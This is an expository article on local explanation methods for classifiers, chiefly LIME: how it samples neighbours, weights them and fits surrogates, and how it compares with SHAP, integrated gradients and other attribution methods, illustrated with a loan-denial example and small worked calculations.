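# How classifiers respond to inputs near an example, and how that response is probed

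## What does it mean to explain a decision by nearby inputs?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or loan applications into approvals and denials. Most classifiers today learn to do this from past examples, and the result is a long calculation that nobody can read as a list of reasons. People affected by the decisions still want reasons, and sometimes the law entitles them to some. In the United States, a lender that turns an applicant down must send a notice listing the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, take the rules to require that those reasons reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. One way to find them without examining the calculation itself is to change the input slightly, many times, and record how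 the output changes.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, use the example of a 32-year-old with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, whose loan application an automated system denies. Suppose the classifier turns her details into a score between 0 and 1, that the bank approves at 0.50 and above, and that her score comes to 0.41. Her age, income and balance fix a point in a space with three dimensions, one for each feature. The points where the score sits exactly at the threshold make up the decision boundary, a surface with approvals on one side and denials on the other. (With more than two classes the decision is the class with the highest score, and the boundary lies wherever two classes tie for first place.)

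From a denial letter, the applicant learns only which side of the boundary her own point lies on. She doesn't learn how far away the boundary is, in which direction, or whether it is smooth or ragged. In the example, the bank also tells her that she would have got the loan with $14,000 in the account. That gives her a second point, but she will probably infer too much from the two. She may assume that $15,000 would also be enough, or that the offer will still stand in two years, when she has saved the money and turned 34, but neither follows. Günther and colleagues plot the boundary of a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees, and in their plot going past the recommended change leads to refusal again. The applicant cannot know from the letter alone whether her bank's model behaves like that.

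More queries near her application would help if the classifier is simple enough there to describe. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) suggest that the decision boundary may be arbitrarily complex over the whole space of inputs, but that there is a good chance it is clear and simple close to any one point. All methods in this family depend on that assumption, which can hold for one classifier and fail for another.

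### The recipe

The first step is to choose which parts of the input may vary. For the loan, these are the three numbers on the form. For a photograph, single pixels would mean nothing to a reader, so the usual units are superpixels, which are patches of similar adjacent pixels that the method switches on or off as a whole. For a text, the units are usually words. These units are called interpretable features, and the classifier may use quite different features internally.

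The second step generates altered inputs, often thousands of them, called neighbours. One might be an applicant of 33 with $3,100 in the bank, and another an applicant of 32 with an income of $56,000. The input being explained is the query point, and the distribution that the neighbours are drawn from is the neighbourhood. The third step runs the classifier on every neighbour and records the scores. Nobody needs to know whether these imaginary people would repay a loan, because only the classifier's scores are used. The explanation therefore describes the classifier, whether or not it is right, rather than actual creditworthiness.

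This step treats the classifier as a black box, querying it without looking inside. Guidotti and colleagues assume the method can make as many queries as it needs. They think this is reasonable in a court dispute or when a company stress-tests its own product, but an applicant at home does not have that access.

The last step boils the answers down to something a person can take in. Often this means fitting a surrogate, a simple model such as a weighted sum or a small decision tree, to the classifier's outputs on the neighbours, and reading the surrogate in place of the classifier. For the applicant the summary might take any of these forms:

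- An attribution is a number for each feature, for instance −0.08 for her balance, −0.02 for her income and +0.01 for her age.
- A rule is a condition under which the decision stays the same, such as "balance under $5,000 and income under $55,000: deny".
- A counterfactual is a nearby input with a different outcome, here the same woman with $14,000 in her account.

The steps are easy to separate, and researchers have recombined them in many ways. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, described 26 existing methods by three choices: how the method removes a feature, which output of the model it examines, and how it summarises each feature's influence. They then built more than 60 new methods by mixing these choices. With so many variants, readers need to know which one suits their purpose. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining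 explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, also start from a refused credit application. The customer may want to know how she differs from similar people who were given credit, while a regulator looking at the same model may want signs of discrimination. Poyiadzi and colleagues complain that most methods never state which of these questions they answer.

### What counts as near

Nothing in the data determines whether the applicant is nearer to a person one year older or to a person with $1,000 more in the bank. A common convention is to divide each feature by its spread in the training data, so that a typical difference in age counts as much as a typical difference in savings. A different convention would produce different neighbours.

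The difficulty is worse for images and texts. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can put it at a large pixel-by-pixel distance from the original, although any viewer would take the two for the same picture. Deleting "not" from "not a good film" reverses the opinion, although all the remaining words are in the original. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the widely used method LIME, suggests one distance for texts, based on the words they have in common, and another for images.

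A third way to define nearness uses predictions. *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (2018) describes MAPLE, a method that trains a random forest and weights each training example by how often it lands in the same leaf of a tree as the query point. Two applicants who often share a leaf count as close, even if their incomes are very different. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude more generally in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that locality is a modelling assumption and not only a matter of geometry.

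Poyiadzi and colleagues used a small demonstration to show how much the choice of neighbours matters. They trained a neural network on a toy dataset with two features, picked one query point, and plotted the neighbours that several surrogate methods would use for that point. The clouds of points hardly resembled one another. One method centred its samples on the nearest point of the opposite class instead of on the query point. Surrogates fitted to different clouds describe different parts of the classifier, so two explanations can disagree without either containing an error.

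Some neighbours are close to the example but unlike anything in the classifier's training data. These are called out-of-distribution inputs. If the loan form also asked for years in employment, changing the applicant's age to 19 while leaving twelve years of work in place would not describe a real person. Greying out half a photograph can also produce an image unlike those used in training. The classifier still returns a score for such inputs, but its training gives no reason to expect a sensible one. Sarpong and Commey call its behaviour on these inputs "extrapolation, not interpretation".

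Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested eleven kinds of filler for pixels removed from images, including black, blocks of average colour and random noise. Fillers that removed more of the evidence for the class also moved the image further from the training data. When an image consisted entirely of filler, the classifier still confidently assigned it a class in most cases. A fall in the score after a change may therefore reflect the loss of an important feature, or merely the strangeness of the altered image. Strange inputs are valid to use when someone wants to know what the function computes on every possible input, but they are a poor guide to why the bank refused this applicant.

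### How to judge an explanation

Four measures recur when researchers test these methods, and they do not measure the same thing.

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the classifier's on a stated set of inputs. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) measure how accurately a surrogate reproduces the classifier's decisions inside a ball around the query point. The result can depend on the ball's radius, so a fidelity score means little if the radius isn't given. For three query points in a toy dataset, LIME's surrogates scored clearly worse in small balls than in large ones, because they had captured the overall shape of the decision boundary but missed the part near the query point.

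A surrogate can also match the classifier on nearby inputs but disagree with it on the input being explained. On a dataset of 1,000 German credit records, Guidotti and colleagues report that their surrogate had a fidelity of 0.988 on the neighbours used to train it, but matched the classifier's decision on the query point only 92.5% of the time. For roughly one applicant in thirteen, the explanation therefore came from a model that disagreed with the decision it was meant to explain.

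An attribution needs no surrogate, and a related measure exists for that case. Write φ for the attribution, treated as a list of slopes, s for the score, x for the query point and I for a random change. The attribution predicts that taking I away from x will lower the score by φ·I. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Lower is better, and the result depends on which random changes the tester draws.

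Stability is how little the explanation changes when someone repeats the sampling or moves the query point slightly. One standard measure is the largest change in the attribution over all points within a distance r of the query point. *Unifying VXAI*, a 2025 review of evaluation metrics, leaves the choice of neighbourhood to depend on the domain and the use, so measuring stability also requires deciding which inputs count as near. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) note in *Which LIME should I trust?* that the reader of an unstable explanation cannot tell whether the method or the classifier caused the instability, which makes the explanation hard to act on. High stability alone is little evidence that an explanation is good. A method that returned the same attribution for every applicant would be perfectly stable but useless, and an accurate explanation should change near an irregular decision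 boundary.

The deletion test checks an attribution by removing features one at a time, starting with the top-ranked, and tracking the score for the predicted class. If the ranking is right, the score should fall fast. A one-step version, comprehensiveness, removes all the top-ranked features together and measures the drop. Sufficiency keeps only those features and measures how much of the score remains. The two measures can conflict. For example, a bank might approve anyone with either large savings or a wealthy guarantor, and an applicant might have both. An explanation that names only her savings passes on sufficiency, because savings alone secure the loan, but fails on comprehensiveness, because removing them changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others.

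Removing a feature means replacing it with some filler, and the choice of filler can change which attribution method scores best. Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using over 2,000 photographs and one image classifier, and found that the order of the methods changed with the filler. They traced the cause in a simple model whose score is a weighted sum of the features. Setting feature i to zero lowers the score by its weight times its value, wᵢxᵢ, so the test favors methods that rank features by that product. Adding random noise to the feature instead changes the score by wᵢ times the noise, so the test favors methods that rank features by weight alone. Both rankings are valid because they measure the effects of different changes to the feature.

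The fourth measure is agreement with features that people marked as important. Annotators highlight the words that justify calling a review positive, or draw a box around the dog in a photograph, and the tester computes the overlap with the explanation. An explanation that looks reasonable to people can score well even if it doesn't describe the classifier correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it then labeled animals by their background. Annotators would have marked the animal, so a correct explanation, which would point to the snow, would have scored badly. Sarpong and Commey call agreement with people plausibility and agreement with the model faithfulness, and they warn that overlap scores conflate the two.

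### From explanation vectors to LIME

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed a local explanation that applies to any classifier. Where the classifier outputs a probability p(x), their explanation vector is the gradient at the query point x₀:

η(x₀) = ∇p(x), evaluated at x = x₀

Each entry in the gradient is the rate at which the probability changes as one feature increases, with the others held fixed. If the entry for the loan applicant's balance were 0.009 per $1,000, a straight line from her score of 0.41 would reach the threshold after another $10,000. This estimate is reliable only if the slope stays the same over the whole $10,000, which the gradient can't show because it describes only inputs arbitrarily close to hers.

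Some classifiers return only a class, so there is no probability whose gradient can be computed. For these, the paper describes training a second classifier on the labels the first one assigns, and computing the gradient of this copy instead. The copy estimates the probability of a class at any point from the labels of the training points around it, weighting closer points more heavily. On images of handwritten twos and eights, it assigned a different class from the original in 2% of test cases.

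In the most informative experiment, Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier on 2,000 compounds to predict which ones cause mutations in DNA, describing each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures. They then computed explanation vectors for 4,512 other compounds. Of the ten substructures chemists already knew to be toxic, nine had mostly positive gradients, and all five known to reduce toxicity had negative ones. Epoxides, a type of ring-shaped chemical group, generally make a compound mutagenic, and the gradients reflected this except in steroids, where nearly all of them were just below zero. Toxicologists had described steroids' immunity to this effect in 1983. Explaining decisions one at a time revealed this exception, which a single ranking of features for the whole dataset would have hidden.

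As its inventors note, the method can fail to explain a decision far from any boundary, because the gradient is zero at the centre of a cluster, where the probability peaks. Second derivatives can show which feature matters there, but not which direction of change matters. Where the probability is completely flat, they are also zero and provide no explanation.

Larger changes to an input can reach past a flat spot in the classifier's output. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko made such changes in 2008, leaving features out and measuring how the prediction changed. In 2016, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) combined these omissions with a surrogate model. For each query point, it switches words or superpixels off and fits a new small linear model to the resulting scores. Knab and colleagues counted 21,343 papers citing LIME by January 2025.

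Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME against the 2009 method on reviews of books and DVDs. They built classifiers that relied on at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words an explanation should find without asking annotators. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. The 2009 method, which uses the gradient of a copy of the classifier, recovered far fewer. They thought this was probably because such a high-dimensional classifier is hard to copy accurately.

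## How does LIME turn samples into an explanation?

LIME's explanation is a sum with one term for each interpretable feature. The method records every neighbour as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 where the neighbour shares the query point's word, superpixel or range of values and a 0 where it doesn't. Writing z′ for such a row and d for the number of features, the surrogate is

g(z′) = β₀ + β₁z′₁ + … + β_d z′_d

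The coefficients β₁ to β_d are the attributions that the user sees.

A blog post in LIME's code repository shows how to read LIME's coefficients. A random forest of 500 trees sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist ones, and was right on 92.4% of test messages. It gave one message a probability of 0.57 of being atheist. LIME's coefficients for the words "Host" and "NNTP" were 0.14 and 0.12, so deleting both words should lower the probability to about 0.31. Deleting them did bring the probability close to that. The forest classified this message correctly but for a bad reason, since both words belong to the message header and have nothing to do with religion.

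### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues pick the surrogate that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (s(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the neighbours z. For each one, s(z) is the classifier's score for the class in question, and the squared bracket is the surrogate's error. The weight π(z) makes errors on close neighbours count for more:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

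Here D is the distance from the query point x, and σ is the kernel width. A neighbour at distance σ has weight 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has weight 0.02. The released code takes the square root of this expression, so its weights fall off more slowly for the same σ.

The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. In the 2016 paper, it limits explanations to K features by being zero for an explanation with at most K features and infinite for a longer one. Searching every set of K features would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose the features with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. They then refit the coefficients of the chosen features by ordinary least squares.

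The package doesn't do this by default. For texts and tables, it first fits a model with all the features, then uses that fit to choose up to ten to return. If the user asks for six or fewer, it adds features one at a time instead. The final fit is a ridge regression, which adds the sum of the squared coefficients to the error and so pulls every coefficient towards zero. This pull is negligible with thousands of neighbours at ordinary weights, but it matters when the weights are tiny.

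Running the classifier on the neighbours takes most of the computing time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 neighbours. Explaining a prediction by Inception, a large image classifier, took about ten minutes.

### Tables

For a numeric column such as account balance, LIME divides the training data into four bins, each containing a quarter of the people. The interpretable feature is whether a neighbour falls in the same bin as the query point. An explanation therefore has lines such as "balance under $5,000: −0.08", where the weight of −0.08 applies to the whole bin.

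To make a neighbour, the code picks a bin for each column at random and then draws a value inside that bin from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. It treats the columns separately, so it can produce a 19-year-old with twelve years of employment. The classifier scores these values, while the regression uses only the ones and zeros.

This sampling does not use the applicant's own age, income or balance. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) points out that two query points in the same bins share one sampling scheme. Descriptions of LIME often suggest that the sampling does depend on the applicant's exact values. According to the project's README, the method will "sample instances around X", where X is the query point. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) also describes samples from a local neighbourhood.

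In Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, a copy of LIME's table module, a setting called `sample_around_instance` centres the samples on the query point, but it is off by default and has no effect unless the user also turns off the bins. If the user turns off the bins but leaves this setting off, the samples centre on the average of the training data.

Any locality must therefore come from the weights, and for tables these are weak. By default the squared distance is the number of columns in which a neighbour falls in a different bin, and the kernel width is 0.75√d. (The two analyses by Garreau and von Luxburg give the default as 0.75d and √(0.75d), neither of which matches the code.) For a loan form with three columns, the weights are:

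| Columns in a different bin | Weight | Expected number among 5,000 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 78 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 703 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 2,109 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 2,109 |

A 61-year-old with an income of $140,000 and $90,000 in the bank may share none of the applicant's bins, but still counts 41% as much as someone who shares all three. The people who share none of her bins have about eleven times the total weight of those who share all of them. Adding columns doesn't lower the minimum weight of 0.41, because the kernel width grows with the number of columns. The explanation therefore compares her with the training population in general, giving somewhat more weight to people like her.

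The quartile bins and the 5,000 neighbours already appear in the documentation of an older version of LIME. The repository's list of planned improvements includes finding better ways to sample around a data point in a table.

### Text and images

LIME makes neighbours of a text by deleting words. It picks a random number of words to delete, from one to all of them, and then chooses which ones. Deleting a word removes every occurrence of it, unless the user asks for each position to count separately. The default is again 5,000 neighbours. The distance is based on the angle between the rows of ones and zeros for the original text and the neighbour, and a text that has lost half its distinct words gets a weight of 0.50.

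For an image, LIME divides the picture into superpixels with the Quickshift algorithm, then creates each neighbour by hiding each superpixel with probability one half. It makes 1,000 neighbours by default. The weights follow the same curve as for text, so a neighbour with half its superpixels hidden again gets a weight of 0.50.

Deciding by coin flip whether to hide each superpixel almost never produces an image close to the original. If a picture has 50 superpixels, most neighbours will show between 18 and 32 of them, and the chance that even one of the 1,000 neighbours shows 40 or more is about 1%. The regression therefore describes how the classifier scores half-hidden pictures, which its training may not have covered. A narrower kernel can't add closer neighbours, because it only reweights the ones already sampled.

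The explanation also depends on what replaces the hidden superpixels. In the 2016 paper, they turn grey. According to the code's comments, they are filled with the average colour of the image, but the code fills each superpixel with its own average colour. An even patch of blue sky hardly changes when it is filled this way, so it will get a coefficient near zero even when the classifier relies on it heavily.

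Some properties of an image can't appear in the explanation, whatever filler replaces the absent patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The tone belongs to the whole picture, so a list of present and absent patches can't express it.

### A two-word review

A toy example shows what the kernel width does to an explanation. Suppose a classifier gives the review "not good" a positive score of 0.1. There are only three ways to delete words from it, so every possible neighbour fits in a short table:

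| Text | Positive score |
|---|---|
| not good | 0.1 |
| good | 0.9 |
| not | 0.3 |
| (empty) | 0.5 |

Adding "good" to the empty text raises the score by 0.4, but adding it to "not" lowers the score by 0.2. The surrogate has only one coefficient per word, so it cannot represent both effects. If all four texts have equal weight, the coefficient for "good" is the plain average of the two effects, +0.1. The same averaging gives −0.5 for "not".

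Narrowing the kernel shifts the compromise towards what happens close to the full review. Let w be the weight of a text with one word missing, relative to the full review, so that the empty text has weight w². Least squares then gives

β_good = −0.2 + 0.6 · w/(1 + w)

β_not = −0.8 + 0.6 · w/(1 + w)

With w = 1, these are the equal-weight coefficients, +0.1 and −0.5. As w approaches zero, they approach −0.2 and −0.8, the effects of deleting one word from the actual review, so the coefficient for "good" changes from positive to negative. At w = ½ it is zero, and a reader would conclude that "good" has no influence, although deleting it changes the score in both contexts.

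Both signs are correct. The positive sign means that the word tends to raise the score across the altered versions of the review, while the negative sign means that it lowers the score of the review as written. Drawing more samples wouldn't remove this difference, because the example has no sampling error.

With the package's default settings, about half of the 5,000 neighbours are empty texts, with a weight of 0.0003 each. The rest are split between "good" and "not", with a weight of 0.50 each, and the original review appears only once. The one-word texts therefore dominate the fit. The coefficients are about +0.19 for "good" and −0.41 for "not", and the surrogate scores the review at 0.49 instead of the classifier's 0.1. A two-word review is an extreme case, since a longer one would have many neighbours that lack only a few of its words. Comparing the surrogate's score for the query point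 with the classifier's takes no extra queries, and here it would have revealed the problem.

### Where the coefficients settle

As the number of neighbours grows, LIME's coefficients settle at fixed values, and mathematicians have worked out what some of these are. In their first analysis, Garreau and von Luxburg assume a model whose score is itself linear:

s(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + b

They also assume that neighbours are drawn from a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, that weights depend on the ordinary distance between points, and that there is no penalty on the coefficients. Under these conditions, each β_j is proportional to a_j, the partial derivative of the score with respect to feature j. Features that the model ignores get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise.

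However, the factor of proportionality can differ between features. In one experiment with ten features, the score was 10x₁ − 10x₂, so only the first two features mattered, and they mattered equally. LIME's coefficients for them were about 11.4 and −4.1. LIME identified the right features and signs, but the sizes of the coefficients made the first feature look nearly three times as important as the second.

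This is because each coefficient in the formula is the slope a_j multiplied by a difference between two weighted averages of feature j, one over the neighbours inside the query point's bin and one over those outside it. This difference depends on where the bin lies and on how the kernel weights the neighbours. If the two averages are equal, the coefficient is zero however steep the slope is. Garreau and von Luxburg made them equal by changing the kernel width in the same experiment from 1 to 0.53. The second feature disappeared from the explanation, although the score depended on it as much as before.

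The width at which a feature disappears from the explanation depends on the feature's bin and on where the query point falls inside it, so a width that keeps a feature in one applicant's explanation can remove it from another's. Garreau and von Luxburg found no principled way to choose the width. They also show that the surrogate's score at the query point generally differs from the model's, even for the very simple model they analyze.

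Garreau and von Luxburg's second analysis covers the package's defaults for tables, except for feature selection. They assume only that the score is bounded, and they confirm that the default ridge penalty makes no visible difference with 5,000 neighbours and a reasonable width. The coefficients depend on the query point only through the bins its values fall into. If the lowest bin for balances ends at $5,000, two applicants with balances of $1,000 and $4,900 who are alike in everything else get the same explanation. A third with $5,100 may get a completely different one, however the classifier behaves around $5,000.

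When the kernel is so wide that all neighbours count equally, their formula simplifies to

β_j = (average score with feature j in the same bin as x) − (average score with feature j in any other bin)

The default weights for tables range only from 0.41 to 1, so a default explanation is close to a comparison between people in the applicant's bracket and everybody else. If the score is linear and the feature has a bell-shaped distribution, an applicant in the top quarter gets a coefficient roughly four times as large as one just above the middle, and an applicant just below the middle gets a coefficient with the opposite sign, although the slope is the same for all three. A user who reads the coefficient as "how much the score changes if I save more" will therefore be misled.

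The wide-kernel comparison can also hide a feature that matters. Suppose a classifier gives low scores to incomes in the first and third bins, high scores to those in the second, and very high scores to those in the fourth. If the average over the other three bins equals the score in the second, an applicant in the second bin gets a coefficient of zero for income. Decision trees cause a separate problem because they split the data at thresholds that need not match LIME's bins. Garreau and von Luxburg found artefacts in explanations of such models that could mislead a reader.

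Mardaoui and Garreau extended the analysis to text and images in 2021. For images, a coin flip decides whether each superpixel is shown or hidden, so with a wide kernel a superpixel's coefficient is the average score when it is visible minus the average score when it is hidden. If the classifier can recognise an object from either of two patches, the object will contribute to both patches' coefficients, because only the first patch is visible in a quarter of the neighbours and only the second in another quarter.

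Texts need a correction, because LIME draws the number of deleted words first. A neighbour that has lost one word has probably lost many others as well, so the plain difference between texts with and without a word would also pick up the effects of the rest. In a long text where a few words carry the score, the wide-kernel coefficient is approximately

β_j ≈ 3 · (A_j − Ā)

where A_j is the average score over the neighbours that keep word j, and Ā is the mean of A_j over all the words. The factor of 3 undoes the overlap. If only the word "awful" affects the score, then among neighbours that keep some other given word, about two in three also keep "awful". The gap between A_j for "awful" and the mean is then only a third of its true effect.

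### Why two runs disagree

All these results describe what happens when the number of neighbours is very large. A real run draws a finite number at random, so a second run on the same input gives somewhat different coefficients. This instability has become one of the most common complaints about LIME, although Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made it "fairly robust to sampling noise". If LIME is repeated with the input and the classifier unchanged, any variation must come from the method.

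The variation is larger when the surrogate misses more of the classifier's behaviour. If the surrogate's errors on an image's neighbours are typically around 0.2, the sampling error in each coefficient is about 0.013 with 1,000 equally weighted neighbours. That error matters little for a superpixel with a coefficient of 0.3. But if 100 superpixels share a total effect of 1, their coefficients average 0.01, and their ranking is largely due to chance. Halving the error takes four times as many neighbours. Researchers have proposed several better approaches than running the classifier more often.

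DLIME, which Zafar and Khan published in 2021, removes the randomness. It groups the training records into clusters, uses the query point's nearest records to assign it to a cluster, and fits the linear model to that cluster. Two runs then give identical explanations. However, the user needs real data, and the result depends on the clusters. If a cluster is small or extends far from the query point, DLIME will return the same poor explanation every time.

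S-LIME, by Zhou, Hooker and Wang, keeps the random sampling but uses a statistical test to determine how many neighbours to draw. It adds features to the explanation one at a time, and at each step tests whether the best candidate's lead over the second-best is larger than chance would explain. If it isn't, S-LIME draws more neighbours and tests again. The number required grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two candidates, so halving the gap quadruples the number. The method works well when a few features clearly dominate but needs many neighbours when two are almost tied, although in that case their order matters little to a reader.

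BayLIME, by Zhao and colleagues, averages each coefficient estimated from the samples with a prior estimate, which might come from another explanation method, and weights the two by their precision. If the prior is 0.10, the sample estimate is 0.04 and both are equally precise, BayLIME returns 0.07. Because the prior is the same in every run, the result here has only half the sampling noise, but any error in the prior also affects every run.

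Tan, Tian and Li's GLIME, from 2023, addresses a problem that arises when a user narrows the kernel to get a more local explanation. Suppose an image has 50 superpixels and the kernel halves a neighbour's weight for each one hidden. Coin flips hide about 25 of them, so a typical neighbour has a weight of about one in 33 million. By a standard measure of effective sample size, 1,000 neighbours sampled this way carry about as much information as five equally weighted ones. The ridge penalty hardly matters at ordinary weights, but at weights this small it outweighs the data and pushes all the coefficients towards zero.

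GLIME favours close neighbours through the sampling instead of the weights. In this example, it would hide each superpixel with a probability of one third and weight all the neighbours equally. The regression estimates the same coefficients as before, because each pattern of hidden superpixels appears in proportion to its old weight, but now all 1,000 neighbours contribute. Laugel and colleagues argued for local sampling in 2018, as SLDS LMU's *Chapter 13 LIME and Neighborhood* notes. Of the four remedies, local sampling does the most to make a narrow kernel usable.

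These methods reduce the noise in an explanation, but none of them would determine whether "good" in "not good" gets a positive or negative weight. That depends on the neighbourhood, which the user still has to choose.

### The choice of superpixels

With images, the user also chooses the regions, and the explanation can depend heavily on that choice. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, explained a neural network that sorts scanned pages into 16 types. They focused on invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confused. On a printed page, superpixels cut through some words and merge others with the blank paper around them, though they may pick out a dog on a lawn.

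Telnoff and colleagues compared Quickshift and another standard algorithm, SLIC, with boxes around the text found by character-recognition software and with a plain grid of four by four rectangles. They ran LIME repeatedly on each page and measured consistency as the rank correlation between runs, where 1 means the regions were always ranked in the same order. They measured the surrogate's fidelity as R², the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that the surrogate reproduces. For the insertion test, they started with a masked page and revealed regions from the highest-ranked down, so a high score means the classifier's confidence recovered quickly.

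| Regions | Consistency | Fidelity (R²) | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The ordinary superpixels did badly, and Quickshift, the package's default, was the least consistent. Telnoff and colleagues attribute the alternatives' advantage partly to regions that match a document's structure. The number of regions seems to explain consistency better, because the grid ignores what is on the page and was still the most consistent. When Telnoff and colleagues combined the text boxes with finer and finer grids, consistency dropped as low as 0.62, well below SLIC. We would expect this drop from sampling error, since more regions share the same score and each has a smaller coefficient to estimate.

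The insertion scores are harder to compare. Adding the rest of the page to the text boxes as a single extra region cut their insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18. With the text boxes alone, the background probably stays visible throughout the test, so the classifier starts from an image that still resembles a page. If so, part of the text boxes' lead over Quickshift comes from an easier starting image. The fidelity figures are clearer evidence of a weakness in the method as a whole, because even with the best regions, the surrogate did not account for more than 40% of the variation in the scores it was fitted to.

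Many pages in the dataset carry an identification code that gives away the type of document, and earlier researchers found that classifiers lose much of their accuracy when the codes are covered. An explanation should expose this shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand, and on 15 of them LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region. With SLIC instead, the code reached the top five on only five of those 15 pages. On the other ten, its average rank was about 39, too low for a reader to notice.

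Telnoff and colleagues chose the 15 pages because the text boxes had succeeded on them, so the comparison can't show how often SLIC finds a code that the boxes miss. SLIC fails because it tends to merge the small code with the paper around it or split it between several patches, which leaves the code without a region of its own.

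## Do LIME, SHAP and gradient methods measure the same thing?

LIME is one of many attribution methods. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which bases its scores on game theory, and an older family of methods uses gradients. These methods often disagree about the same decision, even with plenty of samples. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all fit a linear surrogate, but fit it to different neighbours or measure its error differently. They trace much of the disagreement to these differences.

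The differences are easiest to see on a function small enough to work out by hand. Take a score that depends on two features,

s(x) = x₁³ + x₁x₂

and explain its value at the query point (1, 1), where it equals 2. Some of the methods also need a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of every feature. Here the baseline is (0, 0), where the score is 0.

### Eight methods on one function

The plain gradient is (3x₁² + x₂, x₁), which equals (4, 1) at the query point. Raising x₁ by 0.01 therefore raises the score by about 0.04. A variant called gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, and it also gives (4, 1) here because both features equal 1.

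In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) average the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. They found that the gradient for a single pixel could change sharply between two images that look identical to a person, so the slope at one exact point may mean little. For photographs, they suggest noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies. In the example, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives an average gradient of (7, 1). The slope of x₁³ grows with the square of x₁, so the steeper copies raise the average more than the flatter ones lower it.

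*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) introduces C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features. C-LIME adds the same noise but records scores instead of gradients, then fits a linear model without bins, weights or a penalty. It also gives (7, 1). The linear model assigns the query point a score of 5 instead of 2, because 5 is the average score over the noisy copies.

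Occlusion removes one part of the input at a time. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it for photographs in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), where they moved a grey square across the image and monitored the classifier's output. In the example, setting x₁ to 0 lowers the score by 2, and setting x₂ to 0 lowers it by 1, so the result is (2, 1). These add up to 3, which is more than the whole score, because the product x₁x₂ becomes 0 when either feature is set to 0, so occlusion counts it twice.

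Shapley values avoid the double counting. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. Start from the baseline, switch the features on one at a time in a random order, and credit each feature with the change in the score when it arrives. Its Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

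The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the example, x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 1.5. x₂ adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5. The two values add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score, a property called completeness.

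Shapley values can differ sharply from occlusion. For example, a bank might approve anyone with either large savings or a wealthy guarantor. If an applicant has both, occlusion gives each feature zero credit because removing either one changes nothing, while Shapley values give each feature half the credit.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, are also complete. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the query point, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the distance each feature has moved:

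IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to handle flat stretches, where the plain gradient is zero. If a score rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the integrated gradient is still 1. For the cubic example, integrated gradients give (1.5, 0.5), the same as the Shapley values.

That match is a coincidence. The two methods differ, for example, when the score is the smaller of two features and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller feature all along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally, because neither feature raises the score without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

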